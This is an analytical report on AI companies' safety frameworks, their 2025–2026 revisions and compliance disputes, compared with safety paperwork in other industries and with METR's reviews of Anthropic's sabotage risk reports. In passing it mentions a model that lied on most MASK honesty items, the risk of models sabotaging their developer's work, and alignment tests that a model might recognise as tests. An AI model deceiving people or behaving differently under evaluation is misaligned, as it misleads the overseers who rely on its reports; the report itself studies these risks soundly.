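Under the 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by states. Williams and Freund equate that standard with SL4, the second-highest of RAND's security levels. Version 3.0 moved the requirement into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans for such a model consist of research projects on extreme security, records of all critical AI development work, and other goals from its Roadmap.

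Anthropic justified the change partly by citing RAND's conclusion that SL5 is not currently possible. But the old policy's minimum was SL4, one level lower, and RAND's conclusion does not show that SL4 was out of reach. Anthropic could reply that it had always expected to need more than the minimum, but it could still have kept SL4 as its own commitment and left only SL5 to the industry. It removed the requirement before a model had reached the threshold, at a time when it had no clear way to comply.

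### What counts as automating AI research?

The 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research, one for replacing an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one, two weeks after Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out the lower one.

The lower threshold would not have forced a pause, although dropping it looks like an escape. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic was already writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and it had published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on the day it discussed the threshold. Dropping the threshold therefore saved the company little work. The more important loss was the requirement that the written case show the risk was acceptable, because Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that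 the risk is high.

Anthropic then revised the remaining threshold twice. Version 3.0 described it as the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. If growth in computing power and better algorithms each multiply effective compute by three every year, together they multiply it by nine. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows by a factor of 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

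The July revision made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold increase is two successive threefold increases. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because overall progress would be no faster than before. It argues that such a trend would probably continue steadily, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. A model can also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

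The reasoning is coherent, and Anthropic gave the change its own section in the August 2026 Risk Report. But the threshold also determines which models count as "highly capable". That label triggers the two competitor commitments that can require a delay. It also makes outside review compulsory for heavily redacted Risk Reports. A stricter definition postpones these requirements, and Anthropic adopted it when its models were already doing a growing share of its research.

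The postponement may have been short. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had activated part of its RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The article also describes criticism of the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. This suggests the research threshold was involved, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence.

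### The change without a reason

Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as an ability that needed continuing assessment, but set no threshold for it. One example was the discovery of new chains of zero-day exploits. Anthropic promised to test for such abilities, record any important results, and consider limited access or gradual release for models with these abilities.

Version 3.0 no longer mentioned cyber operations, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in it for the change. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided that cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 was released, Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview. Six weeks later it limited outside access because of the model's hacking ability, much as the deleted passage had suggested.

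Anthropic's staff clearly still cared about the danger, so the deletion does not look like an attempt to avoid work. It may have been an oversight or a decision to handle cyberattacks elsewhere. Still, a policy meant to make a company explain its decisions did not produce an explanation for this one.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if the rating was high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI cut the scale to high and critical, replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement as a main category, and left persuasion to its other policies. None of its models had reached the high rating for persuasion by then, so dropping the category did not allow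 a release that the old rules would have blocked. But a future model would no longer trigger the framework just by being very persuasive.

The 2026 rewrite began differently. Constantin reports OpenAI's view that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and accepted the duties that came with the rating without waiting for a new text. It had also begun to monitor weaker models more closely than the old framework required. This suggests that OpenAI was learning from a failure, though the new framework's final wording matters more than the announcement.

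Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. The first version, in May 2024, set out critical capability levels. In February 2025 the company recommended a security level for each and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. That September it added harmful manipulation to the risks covered and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

The 2026 update added warning levels that a model reaches before the critical ones. These could reduce the pressure to deny that a model has crossed a line, because admitting it has much smaller consequences at an early stage. They also give engineers more time to prepare. But the warnings only work if the company tests each substantially new model, and Google was already in a dispute about such testing.

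### Four disputes about following the rules

A company can loosen a rule by reading it narrowly, without editing it. If staff notice ambiguous wording before a release, argue about what it means and record their reasoning, they have deliberated, even if they choose the convenient reading. They are making an excuse if they release the model first and look for a defence when someone complains, though the public statement may be the same in both cases.

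The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes four disputes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

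The admission on page 29 is evidence of deliberation, because it shows that someone had noticed the problem by the time OpenAI published the report. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, so it was relying on the absence of an ability it could not measure well. Anthropic's 2025 policy took the opposite approach, requiring the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Staff at OpenAI may have discussed this option and rejected it for good reasons, but the public explanation does not show that they did.

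Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini uses more computation on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap probably comes from the extra computation, so an earlier version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison.

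When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that they supported the launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with a separate model card. The Midas Project infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

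If that is right, the first answer was wrong. The second answer could still be true, in which case Google may have followed the rule on testing and failed only to tell the public. But the company mentioned the additional tests only after someone questioned its first explanation. A dated evaluation of the updated model would show whether the tests came before the launch. Without one, this looks more like an excuse than OpenAI's case does, though a badly informed spokesperson could have given the same answers.

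**Grok Code Fast 1.** In August 2025 xAI published its first full framework, six months after the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit. The framework included an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

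By the Midas Project's account, xAI ignored a rule rather than evading it. Users may well ask a coding model fewer questions like those in MASK, but the model can also act on their computers and report on its own work, so a tendency to lie could do more damage there than in a conversation. If xAI believed coding models needed an exception, it had an obvious chance to write one a week earlier. Staff may have debated the question during that week, but nothing xAI has offered in its defence suggests that they did.

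xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. The limit may have led engineers to make the model more honest, which would count as forced work. They may also have tuned the model until it just passed. The score alone cannot separate these explanations, and it is too close to the limit to mean much. On a test with 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points.

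**Anthropic's compliance document.** Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of submitting the RSP. The Midas Project describes it as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic had supported the law, which requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. California can therefore enforce only the vaguer promises in the compliance framework, while the RSP's detailed promises stayed voluntary. Eight weeks later, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from the RSP.

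Anthropic broke no rule by doing this. In the current RSP, it explains that it wants to keep the policy focused on the most important measures against catastrophe and to deal with legal requirements in other documents. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in a different sense from the law. The separation is defensible, because a company that faces fines for missing an ambitious goal will probably set easier ones. Putting the RSP under the law would not have saved the pause commitment, because companies are allowed to revise the frameworks that the law requires.

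The separation makes the RSP much weaker as a binding limit. It shows little about deliberation, because Anthropic explained why it wanted two documents but not why the enforceable one should contain so few specific duties. Including the ASL-3 safeguards would have been a fairly easy commitment, since Anthropic already had them in place and intended to keep them, but outsiders do not know whether anyone at the company argued for it.

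## What required safety documents changed in other industries

California can penalise an AI company for breaking its published safety framework, but the state leaves most of the framework's content to the company. Governments have made rules of this kind for more than fifty years. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) groups them with some voluntary industry codes because both aim directly at how managers assess and plan for risk. Researchers have compared the resulting documents with what happened afterwards, and the outcomes range from a measurable fall in pollution to an aircraft that caught fire eighteen months after its safety paperwork was complete.

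### Environmental impact statements

The US National Environmental Policy Act, signed in January 1970, requires federal agencies to describe a major project's likely environmental effects in a written statement before they approve it. They must also consider alternatives, including doing nothing, and take account of public comments. An agency that has done all this may still choose a harmful project, and in this respect the law resembles Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports. In the law's first decade, 75 agencies wrote 10,475 statements.

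Serge Taylor's *Making bureaucracies think* (1984) explains how requiring agencies to write environmental impact statements could work, even though the rule looked weak. Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbours. To write the statements, agencies had to bring in biologists and other environmental specialists, who then joined the engineers in planning. Outside groups could criticise a draft and sue over a bad one. The internal and external pressures strengthened each other. For example, an engineer had more reason to listen to the agency's own biologist if an opponent might raise the same point in court.

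If Taylor is right, decisions could improve even if the forecasts in the statements were mediocre. *Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) tested the forecasts. The researchers drew a random sample of 150 statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 for fieldwork, on projects such as dams, highways, housing and nuclear plants. These contained 1,105 forecasts. The researchers looked for evidence on 239 predicted or actual effects, using agencies' records and 120 interviews. Paul Culhane also described the work in a paper for Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987).

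Only 15 of the 239 outcomes clearly contradicted the forecast. One concerned a housing development in Virginia, near a firing range that police used. The statement said that bullets could not overshoot the range, but in April 1983 a few dozen hit houses and gardens. Another 65 outcomes were close to the forecast, and 64 fell within the range of a forecast too vague to be wrong. For example, one statement forecast that schools in St Paul had "sufficient capacity" for the children from a new development, which would have fit anything from a fall in pupil numbers to a doubling. Culhane judged about a third of the forecasts tolerably accurate.

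Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts quantified the effect, and only one gave a numerical probability. Forecasts about controversial effects are the most likely to affect a decision, but they were the least accurate, scoring 2.29 on a four-point scale compared with an average of 2.80.

Agencies were better at keeping promises than at making forecasts. The 35 promises to limit harm that the team checked scored 3.28. In Massachusetts, the Corps promised to keep vibration from underwater blasting to 0.5 inches per second at the nearest building on shore, and hired a consultant to measure every blast. In 36 days of blasting, only one reading exceeded the limit, at 0.53, close to the 0.52 produced by a small child jumping on a carpeted floor in the same house. A promise like this has a numerical limit and someone to measure compliance, so it is more like a dated goal in Anthropic's Roadmap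 than a capability threshold.

The study offers little evidence on whether the law changed decisions. The researchers wanted projects with five years of results, so they largely left out those that an agency had dropped after writing a statement, and they did not compare early designs with final ones. The effects that Taylor described would show up in dropped projects and design changes. Culhane nevertheless agreed with Taylor that the law had made agencies think, although they "could think more acutely". He also considered public scrutiny a benefit that had little to do with how many figures a statement contained. Peter Duinker argued in the same volume that a quantitative forecast that proved wrong was better than a qualitative one that could not be tested. Culhane disagreed because Congress had not passed the law to give researchers good data.

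Lynton Caldwell, the law's main architect, warned in 1973 that agencies were treating the statements as ends in themselves, according to *Review of NEPA Decisions*, a report on the Forest Service. The report also says that project planning under the law often takes staff and money away from monitoring. This fits the finding by Culhane's team that adequate numerical data existed for only about half of the effects, so agencies often could not have learned from their own mistakes.

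Impact statements are the closest parallel to AI frameworks because the author usually wants the project to go ahead. But agencies must publish a draft while the decision is still open, and a judge can reject the final version. An AI company normally publishes its assessment when it releases the model or later, and no member of the public can ask a court to send a Risk Report back for more work. Most effects of a highway are also familiar. The team found only one harmful effect that nobody had anticipated at all, the possible release of poisons when the Corps dredged Tacoma's harbour. It was discovered when later studies showed that the sediment was toxic.

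### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The aircraft had a safety case, the kind of structured argument about risk that OpenAI now proposes for training runs. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

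BAE Systems, whose predecessors had designed the aircraft, did most of the work on the safety case. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that destroyed XV230. According to the review's executive summary, BAE gave the impression at meetings in 2004 that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team then dealt with the remaining hazards and rated the fatal one "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

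The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Such judgments are easier with hindsight, but this hazard was straightforward. Fuel could touch pipes at about 400 degrees in a compartment with no fire suppression system, and a duct of the same kind had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was complete.

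People missed the danger mainly because the aircraft type had been flying for more than thirty years and they already believed it was safe. Safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft only in September 2002. By then the important design decisions were decades old, and the fleet was in heavy use in Afghanistan and Iraq. Finding a serious danger would have meant grounding or modifying aircraft that the air force needed.

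One disaster cannot show how often safety cases fail. An accident inquiry examines the safety case that missed a hazard, not the ones that led engineers to remove a hazard, for example by moving a pipe. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable and recommended that the ministry keep them. But the Nimrod disaster shows that a required document, an outside adviser and a formal approval can all be in place without anyone examining the risk.

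The ministry operated the aircraft, was BAE's customer, and ran the system that certified the aircraft as airworthy. An AI company that writes its own framework, assesses its own model and approves its own release is in a similar position. It has less reason to assume that a new model is safe because earlier ones were, though a long run of releases without a catastrophe could encourage that assumption. It also faces a harder problem, because the hazards of AI are less well understood than the danger of fuel touching hot metal, which aircraft engineers already knew about.

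### What makes safety paperwork empty

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen faults in military safety cases. Several arise because the authors set out to show that a system is safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. For this reason, Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename the documents "Risk Cases". Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described a related fault, the "apologetic safety case", whose authors explain why a known defect is acceptable so that nobody has to redesign the product.

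It also matters who writes the documents. Consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, wrote many of them. The people who flew and repaired the Nimrod had no part in its safety case, and few knew it existed. Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, several years before the loss of XV230. A railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and senior executives were surprised by how much their own employees had contributed when asked.

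Safety cases could also be too long. Haddon-Cave found that consultants padded them to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He had seen diagrams of safety arguments that were yards long. Readers may take this complexity as a sign of care and may miss the page that matters. OpenAI's admission about its GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, for example, was on page 29.

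Audits often miss these problems because auditors check whether the organisation followed its procedure. A former railway inspector complained to Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The *London Review of Books* article compares this to the case of a butcher whose inspectors did not notice that the food-safety plan was false. Even a good document loses its value if nobody revisits it as the equipment ages or people start to use the equipment differently.

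Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk, accessible to the people who need them and written in-house, with a major role for front-line staff. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has since included the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors. AI companies already write much of their own assessments, so they can draw on people who know the models. But in-house authors also know which conclusions their employer hopes for. To address this, Kelly recommends treating criticism as a separate skill and having someone other than the author challenge the assumptions.

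### Required plans and a voluntary code

Chemical pollution allows a better test, because thousands of factories make the same kind of decision every year. Since 1987, US factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory.

In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that made factories review their production and write plans for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. The states set neither the goals nor the methods. *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those subject to these laws with the others. The factories that had to plan cut their total releases by more and were more likely to take steps to produce less waste in the first place, for example by changing a process or a raw material.

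Such changes reduce pollution. *The impact of pollution prevention* (2015) estimated that the average source-reduction project lowered releases of the chemical it targeted by 9–16% in its first year. It is therefore plausible that part of the fall came from overlooked improvements that managers found because they had to plan.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, later studied state pollution-prevention programmes more generally. They followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that the programmes reduced an average factory's releases by 11–15%. This supports Bennear's result but does not replicate it, because many of the programmes offered advice, grants or awards rather than requiring a plan.

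Their more useful finding for AI is that filing fees and penalties for non-reporting affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. An earlier study of such programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found that reported releases could rise or fall depending on whether regulators could verify them. Factories supply the register's figures themselves, so some apparent improvements may be changes in reporting. Regulators can measure the solvent in a river, but they have no comparable way to measure how much an AI model helps a novice make a weapon.

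The voluntary programme Responsible Care did much worse. The main US chemical trade association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe, a description that also fits AI.

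Members of the association had to follow more than 100 management practices but could choose their own targets. Using less office paper, for example, was enough to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 factories between 1987 and 1996 to check whether members had become cleaner. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on how large a spill had to be before the law required emergency action. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and product type would normally release, and counted a factory as relatively dirty if it released more.

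Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members in the models that compared the two groups directly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left. None of the models showed that membership helped.

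Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a company could have credited the code for real progress. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention to companies outside it, which would make the comparison unfair to members. Members may also have reported their releases more thoroughly. Even so, these results are hard to read as a success for a code without penalties.

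In two later studies, both from 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that Responsible Care increased members' toxic air pollution by about 16% but cut their industrial accidents by more than two thirds. A voluntary code may work better when it helps a company avoid its own losses. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. AI companies would suffer if a model's weights were stolen, so voluntary rules might do more for security than for risks that fall mainly on the public.

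King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had no "iron fist" of its own either, but it could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. There were also few operators, and regulation limited competition between them. The leading AI companies are also few, but they compete fiercely, and no US agency could order one to stop training based on another's inspection.

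In 2002 the chemical association's representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King's later account, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), cites a federal report according to which his research with Lenox played a direct role in the reform. King and Lenox could do that research only because the law had forced every factory, member or not, to publish the same figures.

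### Privacy assessments in two US agencies

Laws that require a document usually apply to many organisations, so researchers can compare how two of them respond to the same rule. Since 2002 US federal agencies have had to write a privacy impact assessment before they introduce technology that handles personal information. In 2008 Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, compared how two agencies handled this requirement when planning to put radio chips in travel documents. Someone with a suitable reader might be able to read or track such a chip without the traveller noticing.

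The State Department paid little attention to privacy in its early planning for passports with chips. It added protections after it received more than 2,000 public comments on its proposal, nearly all of them critical, and technical experts showed that the chips were less secure than it had assumed. The Department of Homeland Security, which wanted to put chips in foreign visitors' entry forms, examined privacy earlier and more thoroughly.

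Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference largely to the people involved and their position. Congress had given Homeland Security a chief privacy officer by statute. That officer had expert staff, some independence, contacts throughout the department, and outside advisers and overseers who took an interest in the work. The State Department had no comparable office. Taylor had described a similar pattern in the 1970s, in which specialists inside an agency gained influence from critics outside it.

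Two cases cannot rule out other explanations. Homeland Security, for example, was a new department under close political scrutiny. The State Department did change its passport design, because outside criticism made up for a poor internal assessment, but this happened only because the department had to publish its plan before issuing the passports. An AI company could more easily appoint someone like the privacy officer than invite public comments, since it has commercial and security reasons to keep an unreleased model secret.

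### When having to justify a decision improves it

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the same question by telling some people in an experiment that they will have to explain their judgments to someone. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research. They concluded that the prospect of explaining oneself often makes thinking no better, and sometimes makes it worse. It is most likely to produce careful and self-critical thought when:

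- people learn that they will have to explain themselves before they have formed an opinion;
- they do not know what the audience thinks;
- the audience wants an accurate answer and is reasonably well informed;
- the audience is interested in how they reached the decision, and not only in the result;
- they regard the audience's questions as legitimate.

Each condition rules out an easier response. People who know what their audience believes tend to move towards that view. Those who have already committed themselves look for arguments that support their position, so having to give reasons makes them more confident but no more accurate. An audience that knows little may accept any explanation that sounds good. Some errors remain even under the right conditions, because effort does not help people who lack the relevant knowledge, and people trying to be thorough may give weight to irrelevant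 details.

Most of these experiments were short and had low stakes, and a longer one has since qualified the advice about process. In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported on more than a thousand people who forecast world events for ten months. Those who had to answer for their forecasts did better than those who did not. Judging people on accuracy improved their forecasts more than judging them on their reasoning, but judging their reasoning did more to help them share useful knowledge. For an AI company, this suggests scoring predictions whose results arrive within months, such as those about test scores and security deadlines, and examining the reasoning behind the rest.

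The Nimrod safety case failed nearly all of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The team that wrote it started long after the aircraft entered service and knew that the customer expected the aircraft to be safe, and the independent adviser was not well informed. Impact statements come closer to meeting the conditions. An agency may already favour a project when it writes the draft, but the readers include other agencies, local residents, campaigners and possibly a judge, so the agency cannot satisfy them all by adopting one known opinion.

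| Case | Who could impose consequences | Hazards | Challenge from outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact statements | Courts | Mostly familiar | Public comments on a draft | Promises mostly kept; effect on decisions probable but uncounted |
| Nimrod safety case | The ministry itself | Familiar | An adviser who did not read the reports | Fatal hazard rated "Tolerable" |
| State pollution planning | State regulators | Known chemicals | Public emissions data | Larger falls in releases |
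| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nobody in practice | Known chemicals | Public emissions data, but no outside check of the code | No faster fall in pollution; fewer accidents |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Federal regulator | Mostly familiar | Inspectors from the institute and the regulator | Lower accident risk, by Rees's account |
| Homeland Security privacy review | Congress and senior officials | Partly new | Advisers and overseers | Earlier and fuller analysis |

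In the more successful cases, someone who understood the subject could question the work, and the authors had a reason to care about the answer. Public data alone did not make Responsible Care's members clean up faster. The Nimrod had a safety adviser, but the adviser lacked curiosity and did not protect the crew. How much reason an AI company has to care about scrutiny depends on where it operates and what it has promised. Because of penalties in California and the European Union, the largest companies now have more reason than the chemical firms of the 1990s did, but less than nuclear operators.

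The comparison with AI is weakest in how well the hazards are known. Factory managers knew which chemicals to count, and the Nimrod's engineers could have traced every pipe, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a very capable model might cause a disaster. A duty to plan for known risks could make a company more thorough about weapons and cyberattacks but help it little with dangers it has not identified. The Corps, similarly, could not forecast the effects of poisons it did not know were in the harbour.

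Timing is easier to fix. Under OpenAI's proposal, nobody would write the dissent report until the training team had designed its run, and by then the team would know that most of the executives judging the run hoped to continue. Telling the team at the design stage that it will face a dissent would help. It would also help if somebody had already used a veto for a reason the team did not expect, because staff could then no longer be sure which arguments would be enough to win approval.

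## How outsiders can tell deliberation from paperwork

Staff who work on a training run may know whether a dissent report could have stopped it. People outside the company usually see only the documents, often months later. They can examine what a framework commits the company to, whether the company kept those commitments, and how good the reasoning behind a particular decision was. Each needs its own evidence, because a company could follow every rule in a detailed framework and still approve a model because of a bad argument, while a company with a thin framework could argue about a launch for weeks.

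### Scoring the text

A framework's text is the easiest part to examine because companies publish it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria based on the scheme of Campos and colleagues. They published each of the 780 scores with the relevant quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement, so readers can dispute individual marks.

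Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who can challenge a decision | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |

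Companies could improve most on governance, where they can copy one another or older industries. Yet only Anthropic had documented anything like a dedicated risk executive, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Companies had no good example to copy for risk analysis.

Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. Outsiders cannot use such wording to predict whether a company will pause, or to show afterwards that it should have. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for improving risk management inside a company than for holding it to account. This fits Karnofsky's defence of frameworks, but it also means outsiders cannot judge that benefit by reading the frameworks.

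The scores have limits, several of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether anyone carries it out, so a company could quickly raise its score by copying its competitors' best sentences. Two members of the team, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, also helped design the scheme behind the criteria. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, but those marks will matter less to a reader who doubts that anyone can estimate these risks. The grades also predate the 2026 revisions.

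### Checking compliance

Vague wording also makes compliance hard to check. If a company promises to test every new model for hacking ability before release, an inspector can ask for the dated results, but almost anything the company does would satisfy a promise to test "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that California's law is also unclear about what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

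The version of SB 53 that Stanford Law School (2025) analysed in August included a section on independent audits, but the final law does not require them. Companies must describe any role outside evaluators played in assessing a new model, and they may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

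In their November 2026 report on implementing the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still see this as unfinished. They want California to strengthen its network of evaluators and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They also treat how much detail a framework needs as an open question, and the answer will largely determine what an auditor can check.

Illinois went further in July 2026, passing a law that requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this requirement with the California and New York laws. The Illinois law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing their results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit duty begins only on 1 January 2028 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)), so there are no audits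 under it to learn from yet.

In September 2026 California's governor signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. One law bars anyone not on the register from conducting an AI audit, but the laws don't require California developers to hire an auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that Virginia has asked a state commission to recommend how to license auditors.

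A compliance audit can also miss bad reasoning, as the former railway inspector complained to Lord Cullen. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a wider kind of audit. Auditors would get deep access to confidential information and examine how a company makes safety decisions, protects its systems and uses models internally. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and readers can have more confidence in an audit's findings at higher levels.

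### What METR found in Anthropic's arguments

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments come closest to this kind of scrutiny of reasoning. The first, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work or otherwise acting on their own. METR (2025) saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* describes the exercise as practice for possible future duties under the RSP. Anthropic released an internal review as well as METR's.

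A similar review of Claude Opus 4.6 left a more detailed record. On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave METR the full sabotage report, including five passages it planned to withhold from the public. METR also saw a draft of an internal critique and asked more than two dozen questions. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) then published separate reviews of the two versions, so readers can see what changed.

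After the revision, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of these was that Anthropic should state more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as claims that a test could disprove. METR still thought that the alignment tests might be unreliable if the model could recognise them as tests, and that Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

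Anthropic's private answers reassured METR in some ways and worried it in others, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that an automated check had failed to run on 4% of its training tasks. Staff had then reviewed those tasks manually, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also admitted to problems with one experiment's method, which made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had undiscovered faults. A company that only wanted an outsider's approval would have had little reason to volunteer such details.

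METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence, but it isn't available before a release. A reviewer advising on the launch itself would have had to rely much more on arguments that METR considered weak in several places.

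### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's next review covered the part of the February Risk Report about automated research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its older tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

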